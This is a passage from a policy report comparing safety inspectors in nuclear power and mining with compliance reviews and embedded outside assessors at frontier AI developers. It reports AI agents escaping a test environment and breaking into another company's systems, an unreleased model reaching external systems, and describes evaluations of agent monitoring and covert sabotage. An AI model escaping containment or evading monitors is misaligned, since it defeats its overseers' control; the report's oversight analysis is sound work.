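Other protections cost less. Each resident must spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, where she may notice that something accepted as normal at her own plant is unusual. A manager must, if practicable, watch every inspector at work on site at least once a year and assess her objectivity in her annual review. The manual includes suggested questions for the manager, such as whether she independently verifies what the company tells her and whether the facts support her findings. Watching her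 for a day helps the manager judge her manner and methods, but he would have to inspect the same equipment himself to find what she has missed.

One instruction in the manual gives the plant some influence over how the agency sees its inspectors. Senior NRC managers, who decide inspectors' careers, visit each site about every two years and are supposed to ask the company openly for feedback on the regulatory programme. They must check whether any complaint is valid before acting on it. The feedback can expose an inspector who is rude or wrong, but a company might also complain more about a strict inspector than about a lenient one.

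Under the manual, managers must also ensure that inspectors do not track or chart minor issues. This keeps attention on serious faults and presumably prevents trivial ones from being added up against companies. But a serious fault may first appear as a series of trivial ones. At Davis-Besse, the clogged air filters probably looked minor before anyone knew about the hole in the reactor's lid.

Resident inspector posts are hard to fill. The NRC's regional offices report how often a post had no qualified applicants, how often they had to raise a relocation or retention bonus, and how long each site went without a permanent inspector. Departing inspectors can fill in an anonymous survey about why they left. The choices include "Management Promotes Industry Over Adequate Safety", poor pay, childcare and the length of the commute.

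The shortage seems to be getting worse across the agency. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees and gained only 59 over 16 months, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Many of those who left were senior experts. These figures cover all NRC staff and do not count resident inspectors separately. In September 2026, GAO's *Nuclear Power* called on the NRC to improve how it assesses its workforce needs.

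### What official reviews found

Inspectors general and auditors have reviewed several of these programmes, but they mostly measured how much work the inspectors did and how many faults they recorded. The Labor Department's inspector general reported in 2007 that MSHA had not completed all required inspections at about one in seven underground coal mines in 2006. The ban on advance notice and the power to withdraw miners made no difference at those mines when no inspector was there.

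In 2013, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared the four regional offices of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Between 2000 and 2012, inspectors in the western region recorded about two and a half times as many lower-level violations per reactor as those in the south-east. The difference may have been due to worse plants or stricter inspectors in the west. All the inspectors had the same employer and legal powers, so a large difference in strictness would mean that detection depends heavily on local habits. GAO recommended that the NRC find out the cause.

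The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) reported that NRC staff and contractors had identified hundreds of performance deficiencies at operating nuclear plants in two rounds of cybersecurity inspections since 2022. This is good evidence that outside inspectors find deficiencies that operators have left uncorrected, but weaker evidence that the operators did not know about them. Nobody has reported how many deficiencies the inspectors missed.

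These findings matter because the NRC has decided to inspect less. On 25 March 2026 it voted to change its routine inspection programme. Together with changes from 2025 and security changes it was then considering, this reduces inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. The programme originally required about 2,165 hours a year at each site, roughly one person's working year, according to a commissioner's written vote published by the NRC. An NRC spokesman put the average since 2018 at more than 1,900 hours, and a 38% cut from 1,900 would leave about 1,180.

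*Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) describes an internal NRC proposal from before the vote to cut inspection hours by 56% for emergency preparedness, 48% for security, 38% for radiation protection and 30% for reactor safety. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that the first three programmes were mature and "don't yield a lot of findings". An anonymous staff member told Nilsen that NRC inspectors had found significant problems that plants had not. They did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident, but thought that inspectors would miss more.

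Groom's argument is reasonable if inspectors find few violations because there are few. It is much weaker if they overlook most violations, or if plants behave well because they expect an inspection. The NRC cites 25 years of safe operation and long-term improvement in performance, which makes it more plausible that violations are rare, but plants achieved that record under the old inspection hours. The hundreds of cybersecurity deficiencies are also a reason for caution about security, although cybersecurity is only one part of it.

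Some of the changes give inspectors fewer opportunities to find faults. In 2025, NRC staff began guiding inspectors to examine the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of a number between the minimum and the maximum, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC has also eliminated five of the residents' procedures, which had identified few problems, and moved their most important requirements into other procedures. An NRC staff paper describes a reduction in one engineering inspection team from seven people to six. Inspectors will do some inspections remotely when documents and interviews are sufficient, but they cannot notice visible faults, such as rust on a pipe, without seeing the equipment.

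A change to the security drills affects independence more directly. In these drills, mock attackers test whether a plant's guards can defend it. The NRC has led them until now, but by 2028 the plant's operator will lead them while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC will still be able to see whether the guards fail, but the operator may be able to choose an attack that they are good at stopping.

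The effects of these changes will be difficult to measure because the NRC also changed how it assesses the significance of findings, and expects to document fewer of very low significance. The number of recorded findings will therefore probably fall even if nothing changes at the plants. The NRC could learn more by keeping the old inspection hours at a random sample of plants for a few years, or by rechecking some of the shorter inspections.

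FedScoop reports that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut funding for the NRC's inspector general, whose office checks the agency's work, by 24.2%. Funding for the agency as a whole would fall by 8.1%.

The table compares the programmes by what their rules provide, which can differ from what inspectors do in practice.

| Programme | Access | Authority | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
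| Nuclear resident inspectors | Same as a plant employee's; plant may not announce their presence | Record findings; only the agency can order a shutdown | NRC managers |
| Federal mine inspectors | Whole mine; nobody may give advance notice | Can order miners out immediately | MSHA, in the Department of Labor |
| Nuclear operators' quality staff | Enough to identify problems and verify solutions | "Sufficient" authority; power to stop work depends on the operator's programme | A level of the operator's management sufficiently independent of cost and schedule |
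| Drug makers' quality units | All production and control records | Can reject any batch | Not specified in the rule on their responsibilities |
| Laboratories' quality assurance units | Every study, at regular intervals | Report problems and recommend action | Laboratory management and the study director |
| Naval reactor representatives | Stationed at shipyards and other sites | Backed by a director who controls reactor safety requirements | Programme headquarters |
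| Internal auditors | Records, property and staff relevant to the audit | Recommend only | The board |
| Resident bank examiners | Wide access to the bank's records and staff | Can require attention to a problem; formal penalties come from the agency | The bank regulator |

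## Rules on who checks safety compliance at AI developers

At companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, an inspector would mostly be checking compliance with rules that the company wrote itself and could rewrite, whereas a mine inspector enforces rules that Congress and a federal agency wrote.

### What there is to violate

Twelve AI developers published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. A framework sets out which catastrophic risks the company tests its models for, such as help with making biological weapons, and what the company must do when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards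 during development.

An inspector could easily find out whether OpenAI had released a model, but would struggle to prove that the company had not reduced the model's risks "sufficiently". Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty with rules that give quality staff "sufficient" authority. Other rules are much easier to verify. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to share each final, unredacted Risk Report, which assesses the danger from its models, with at least 200 employees. A reviewer could check this with little more than a list of the recipients' names.

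A company that sets its own safety rules can change them after breaking them. In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under its safety policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed tests, and revised the policy to acknowledge that it could not yet predict the margin confidently.

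These changes may well have been sensible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses voluntarily. But a similar delay would no longer be a violation, so a later inspector would not record it as one. NASA's waivers had much the same effect before the Challenger accident.

Security and containment rules are closer to a rule about machine guards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists controls on access to unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), including encryption and approval by more than one person. OpenAI also runs models in a "sandbox", a closed computing environment that restricts outgoing connections by default, and an inspector can test whether a connection is blocked. However, a model may break through such a barrier without any employee intending to break a rule. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*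 (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its sandboxes in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, and that it was also preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework.

Some of these promises are becoming legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to make weaker ones, such as "we may consider" instead of "we will".

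### Checking the company or testing the model

A compliance review checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this from an audit of an AI system and from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks.

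A framework might require a company to test each model's hacking ability before employees may use it. An outside tester who receives the finished model can measure how well it hacks, but cannot tell whether employees used it before the test. A compliance reviewer could find that violation by comparing the usage logs with the test date, without knowing much about hacking. But if the test was too easy, the company could pass the compliance review and still have a dangerous model. Weak rules limited the inspectors at Fukushima in the same way.

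Before 2026, most outside assessments of AI developers tested their models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples: METR tests for dangerous abilities, Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and Irregular for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers also obtained standard certificates for their information security. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that these assessments covered compliance with safety frameworks. The assessments also largely left out the risks from a company's own use of a model before release.

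### Who checks at four developers

Anthropic gives most of the responsibility for its Responsible Scaling Policy to a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer oversees how the company carries out the policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, interprets unclear rules and receives reports of violations. The job therefore combines operational work with inspection. If an employee reports that a release broke the rules, the officer may have to assess a decision that he or she approved. Anthropic does not name the officer's superior in the policy.

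Anthropic has partly addressed this conflict. Employees can report a suspected violation anonymously, and can choose to send it to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report is about the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report involving a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect employees from retaliation for reporting violations. In February 2026, it gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

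These channels can increase the share of known violations that staff report, but they work only if someone has noticed the violation. The policy also provides for a more active search through regular internal reviews and a third-party review about once a year. The third-party review covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that the company wrote a Risk Report on time without judging whether its conclusions were right.

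Anthropic's policy sets weaker rules for choosing the outside reviewer for its annual compliance review than for choosing outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. A Risk Report reviewer's organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect and remove some of the company's directors, must approve the choice. For the compliance review, Anthropic sets no such conditions and says only that it will commission one, as a factory in Gujarat commissioned its own pollution audit before the reform. The clause also does not require Anthropic to publish the result, or to delay anything if the reviewer finds a violation.

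At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI, senior leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The committee can reverse a decision, and senior leadership can decide without the group. The group can challenge a release, but because its members are company leaders, it is not structurally independent of the people who want to release the model.

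On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how it meets legal requirements, including those of California and the European Union. OpenAI describes "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether its risk management follows the framework, and it will assess the framework itself at least once a year. If it finds that it has not adhered to the framework for the purposes of the EU's code of practice, it will write and carry out a plan to fix the problem.

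OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to the framework, and any material changes go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The framework doesn't require anyone to tell either body about a violation, although for EU purposes the Irish board oversees the risks involved. The framework mentions that employees can raise potential safety incidents, but describes no separate way to report that a colleague or manager broke its rules. OpenAI may have such a channel under another policy.

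Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's framework referred to governance reviews without identifying who would carry them out or what they would cover. Microsoft, by contrast, made named categories of senior executives responsible for managing risks and placed its framework under the company's general governance procedures, including independent internal audit. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but the framework did not clearly define that officer's responsibilities. Neither company firmly committed to an outside compliance review.

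### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully it covered it. One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored those on governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency. The overall score is an average that weights the four areas equally.

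Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision from any framework for each criterion would have scored 54%. In governance, which includes decision-making, audit and board oversight, it would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

The table shows the scores of the eight companies for which Stelling and colleagues discuss external review individually.

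| Company | Internal audit | External audit and review | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 7% |

Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver also received 0% for internal audit, which makes seven companies in total. Microsoft had the highest score, but it was unclear whether its auditors would assess AI risks and safeguards or only check that staff had followed procedures.

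A company that scored zero can still have internal auditors. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA probably have auditors who examine their accounts and other controls, since all three are listed on the stock market and Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at listed companies. But these companies did not give those auditors a role in their AI safety frameworks, which should be easier to correct than having no auditors.

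The scores for external review combine different kinds of checking. OpenAI received 50% for promising outside tests of its security and safeguards, but it did not commit to an outside audit of whether it followed its framework. Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, promised a compliance review about once a year. G42's score of 90% warrants some caution because SaferAI had helped write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for each score, so readers can check whether the scores were too generous.

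All these scores measure written commitments, not conduct, so a company could score well while ignoring its detailed framework, or poorly despite good private practices. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Finding out how often companies break such commitments would require access to their internal records.

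The scores are also becoming dated because they cover the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. None of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic's current policy lets outside reviewers of its Risk Reports publish what they like, including criticism of the company, as long as they do not disclose confidential information.

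### The case for internal audit

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should create a permanent internal audit team, the third line in the Three Lines Model, that answers to the board instead of senior management. He wrote that none of the leading developers seemed to have one, judging by public information. A review by the legal department would not count as internal audit in this sense, because the lawyers normally answer to management.

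Schuett's main argument is that the people who build a model often also test it during development. They have strong incentives to release it quickly and may unknowingly play down a worrying result. Pausing development would be extremely costly, so they also have a reason to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. An internal auditor could attend the meeting where staff discuss the results, interview them, read the underlying documents and ask why the company had not tested for a particular danger.

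The board would benefit from an internal auditor because its outside members work part-time and depend on executives for information. The chief auditor can tell them whether to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is. Schuett cites OpenAI's 2023 crisis, when directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them. Schuett does not claim that an internal auditor would have changed the outcome.

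Internal audit could also give employees somewhere to report misconduct. An engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a dangerous test result may be reluctant to tell that manager's boss or to give secret technical information to an outsider. An auditor inside the company can take the information to the board.

Schuett acknowledges that audits have three limits. They take up staff time and may delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. Senior managers can also influence auditors informally, even if the auditors do not report to them. Few people know both auditing and AI, so a developer would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing.

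Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but there is no comparable evidence from AI developers. The argument for internal audit at AI developers relies on the same reasoning as the economic models of independence, including the assumption that the board wants the information. That assumption may not hold at a company whose founders dominate the board.

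Gomez and colleagues turn Schuett's proposal into four practical choices: what to audit, who should do it, how often, and with what access. They compare three levels at which auditors could work:

| Level | What auditors would check | How quickly the findings become outdated | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities and the reliability of safeguards | Quickly | High | High |
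| Surrounding systems | Access controls, logs, monitoring and response to incidents | At a medium pace | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who makes decisions, who can override them and how staff raise concerns | Slowly | Low | Low |

These ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, suggest that a new audit team could begin with governance and surrounding systems, where ordinary audit skills are useful and outside model testers do less of the work. But an auditor who starts there could find every approval in order without noticing that the tests behind them were worthless.

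The timing of audits is a particular problem at AI developers. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears about every 110 days, so a company releasing models at that rate would release about three between annual audits. They suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies. An auditor might examine the board's powers once a year but check the approvals for each release at the time.

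Some see advantages in a mixed staffing arrangement, in which a chief auditor employed by the company brings in outside specialists. The company could let its own auditor see the most sensitive material and give the specialists only what they need. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would let an insider decide what the outsiders see. If the chief auditor had come to serve managers' interests, the specialists might never learn which records were missing.

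### Choosing an outside reviewer

A developer could also, or instead, hire an outside organisation to check its compliance. Homewood and colleagues consider the four largest accounting firms, AI evaluators such as METR, consultants, law firms, specialist AI auditors and security auditors. Accountants know how to check whether an organisation follows its procedures but may not understand a safety test. AI evaluators understand safety tests but may not know how to check whether procedures are followed, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two.

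Both kinds of firm can have conflicts of interest. Large accounting firms also sell consulting, which gives them a reason to be lenient with a potential client. A small evaluator may depend on a few AI developers for most of its work, its access to models and its reputation. Such an evaluator might fail the test that Anthropic sets for reviewers of its Risk Reports.

Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition:

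| | Minimal | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluator | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports, system documents and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice and technical systems |
| Method | Read the framework as written | Turn it into a short list of checks | Turn it into a full list of checks |
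| Published result | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Response to violations | No delay to any work | Delay some work until a few key areas comply | Delay some work until key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimal review would probably detect very few violations. Public documents and organisation charts describe how a company intends to govern itself, and a reviewer who saw only those would have less information than the inspectors at Upper Big Branch, who could read the mine's official examination book. Publishing only the fact that a review took place could also mislead people into thinking the company had passed.

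The list of checks matters because frameworks are often vague. If a framework requires "regular" testing by "qualified" staff, the company and reviewer could agree before the review that this means a test at least every six months, led by someone with specified experience, with a dated report. The reviewer can then mark each item as met or not met. But a company that helps write the list can choose easy checks, so the reviewer should also report where the list is less strict than the framework.

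Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to help partly because people perform better when they anticipate an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior management. But they may censor themselves, and a reviewer who misses a violation can give everyone false confidence.

The most serious objection is that reviewers could leak secrets or expose security weaknesses. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone noticed a fault during a cloud security review and later exploited it to access data held by the bank Capital One. A developer can reduce this risk by recording which files reviewers open, limiting each person's access and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room. But if these precautions let the company choose which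 files reviewers may open, they make violations harder to find.

Under all these options, the company arranges the review voluntarily. Homewood and colleagues do not propose assigning reviewers at random and paying them centrally, as Gujarat did with pollution auditors. The more ambitious designs would let a reviewer see more, but a company that disliked a strict report could still hire a different reviewer the following year.

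### What the law adds

SB 53's fines give a company a reason beyond its reputation to follow its framework, but they may be small compared with the cost of compliance. Suppose a company would lose $10 million by delaying a release for a week to finish a required test. If the state had a 20% chance of detecting the violation and fined the company the maximum of $1 million, the expected fine would be $200,000. Even if detection were certain, a single fine would be only a tenth of the loss from the delay. The company might still comply to avoid bad publicity or further penalties, both of which are more likely if somebody is checking.

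The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", roughly the most capable ones. A provider can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office. Stelling and colleagues explain that the framework must meet specified criteria for risk management, so the company has less freedom to leave out a subject.

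According to Gomez and colleagues, the code also requires a signatory to assign responsibility for assessing how well it manages systemic risks, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. This should make it harder for executives to keep a bad assessment to themselves. But the company can decide who makes the assessment and how to organise the work, so the managers who run development may still have a say over the person checking them.

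## Terms on which outside assessors work inside AI developers

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic offered an external team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). He also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control" (Reuters, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

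Earlier outside assessors saw much less. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release since it launched GPT-4, according to *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote in January that evaluators of AI models often had limited access and information, and little time. An embedded assessor could also read internal logs, question staff, and study models that the company uses but never releases.

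The pledges left most of the details open. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and several AI executives signed later that month, includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter that more than 200 researchers signed: control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

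### Seven questions to settle in advance

Charnock, Williams and six co-authors identify seven questions that a developer and its assessors should settle before they begin work. Five of the eight, including Charnock and Williams, work at GovAI, an organisation that studies how to govern AI.

| Question | Main options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What may assessors examine? | How the company monitors its AI agents; what those agents are able to do; whether models behave as intended | All three, as a minimum |
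| How do they gather evidence? | From systems, staff and documents | From all three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they finish; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses; periodically; after an event; unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
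| What are the terms? | Access rights, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; a statement that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who receives serious concerns? | Nobody formally; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; in time, also a government body if the others fail to act |

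AI agents are models that carry out tasks, such as writing code or running experiments, with little supervision. Charnock and colleagues focus on agents working inside the developer because their mistakes can do harm before the company releases anything. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

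Charnock and colleagues want assessors to combine sources because each can correct the others. Suppose a manager says that somebody reviews every alarm about an agent within an hour. The log may match this claim, but an engineer might explain that a filter discards half of the alarms before they reach the log. Charnock and colleagues also propose that the developer give assessors whatever they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them. The assessors could then at least report what they had not seen.

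The developer would see each report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The assessors would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response, listing the recommendations it planned to adopt.

### Difficulties with the proposal

Developers worry that assessors will carry valuable knowledge to a competitor. An assessor on site may overhear a conversation about a new training method or learn from an engineer how the company solves a problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting and recording access, as in a compliance review, and adding escorts, company-owned devices and a waiting period before assessors can join a competitor. The worry is reasonable, given that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers stole one of its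 access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

Precautions such as escorts and access logs could give managers advance notice of what an assessor is investigating. An escort hears her questions, and a log shows which files she opens. Managers could then prepare an explanation or warn the staff she is likely to question next. A developer could reduce this problem by letting only its security staff see the logs.

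Assessors' records can also become evidence in court. Charnock and colleagues cite an American case in which a judge ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them. OpenAI already faces this risk. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its new assessors. The state's attorney general said that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control".

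Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could allow a developer to withdraw before the assessors publish their findings. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would have the most reason to withdraw when the findings were worst. The published reports would therefore make developers look safer than they were.

The work also takes a lot of labour, and few organisations are qualified to do it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident using about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. At five seconds per entry, one person would need about 42 working weeks to read the message board alone. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in model usage credits.

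Assessors who are continuously present at a company may also lose their independence through long contact with it. The research on repeat visits by medical-device investigators suggests that this is a serious risk. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge it and suggest that an assessor's colleagues who do not work at the developer should periodically review the findings. These reviewers could notice a weak argument, but not a problem that the embedded assessor had stopped noticing and left out of her notes. Rotating assessors would deal with that better, although it is difficult when so few people are qualified.

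### METR's team at Anthropic

METR had already tried a small version of this arrangement. In March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks testing how well Anthropic monitored its agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Negotiating a permanent arrangement was harder. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

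Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that its past evaluators controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (alignment is whether a model does what its developers intend).

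METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

News reports differ on what METR can see at Anthropic. Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture would remain off limits. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describes customer data, privileged information and certain details of architecture as subject to redaction. If METR can read this material but not publish it, it can still take it into account in its conclusions, but if it cannot read it, it will miss any fault there. The restriction on privileged information may matter most for detecting violations,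 since a company's lawyers are likely to handle the most serious suspected ones.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.
- In the highest tier, they have access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the middle tier's. Only METR is in this tier.

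SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Expanding access gradually makes sense when a company does not yet know whether it can trust an evaluator with its secrets. But Anthropic will decide whether its own reviewer moves up a tier, which resembles a plant manager writing his safety officer's appraisal. Anthropic could avoid this conflict by letting another body, such as its Long-Term Benefit Trust, make that decision.

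Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the use of resident examiners in large banks. But a bank cannot choose its examiners or end their access, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer, whereas large banks have teams of examiners and rotate their staff. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents, but he calls the arrangement a pilot and prefers it to having no embedded assessors. Six people are more useful than one person for three weeks, but METR will have to leave large parts of the company unexamined. Its reports will be easier to interpret if they list those parts.

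### OpenAI's pilot with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and gave each a separate task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
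- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models late in their training.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. In the first stage, the team will have access to selected models, including unreleased ones, and to versions saved during training. It will also have access to relevant training data, monitoring systems, and records of flagged behaviour and of changes staff made during training. OpenAI can restrict access for security or technical reasons, or to protect its intellectual property, according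 to The Geek's Russian article on the pilot, *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

OpenAI has approved certain employees to speak to the assessors. If anyone else contacts Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved.

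A separate rule covers what Apollo may publish from these conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team turned off a monitor for a week to speed up training. Apollo cannot publish this on her word alone. It must either confirm this independently, perhaps from the monitor's log, or ask OpenAI to formally attest that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

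This rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, and a refusal has some downside because readers may draw their own conclusions from it. But if the log is missing, the engineer's account may be the only evidence. The request for an attestation could also identify her if only a few people knew about the monitor. The rule therefore works best for facts that leave a record, but assessors need employees' help least with those facts.

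OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. It is unclear who would settle a disagreement over what is confidential. It is also unclear whether assessors have accepted limits on their later employment. In October, Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators were discussing a rule to stop staff embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

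These terms are better than those of an earlier exercise at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the company's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had escorts on site and used devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

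### Whether the pilot meets the pledge

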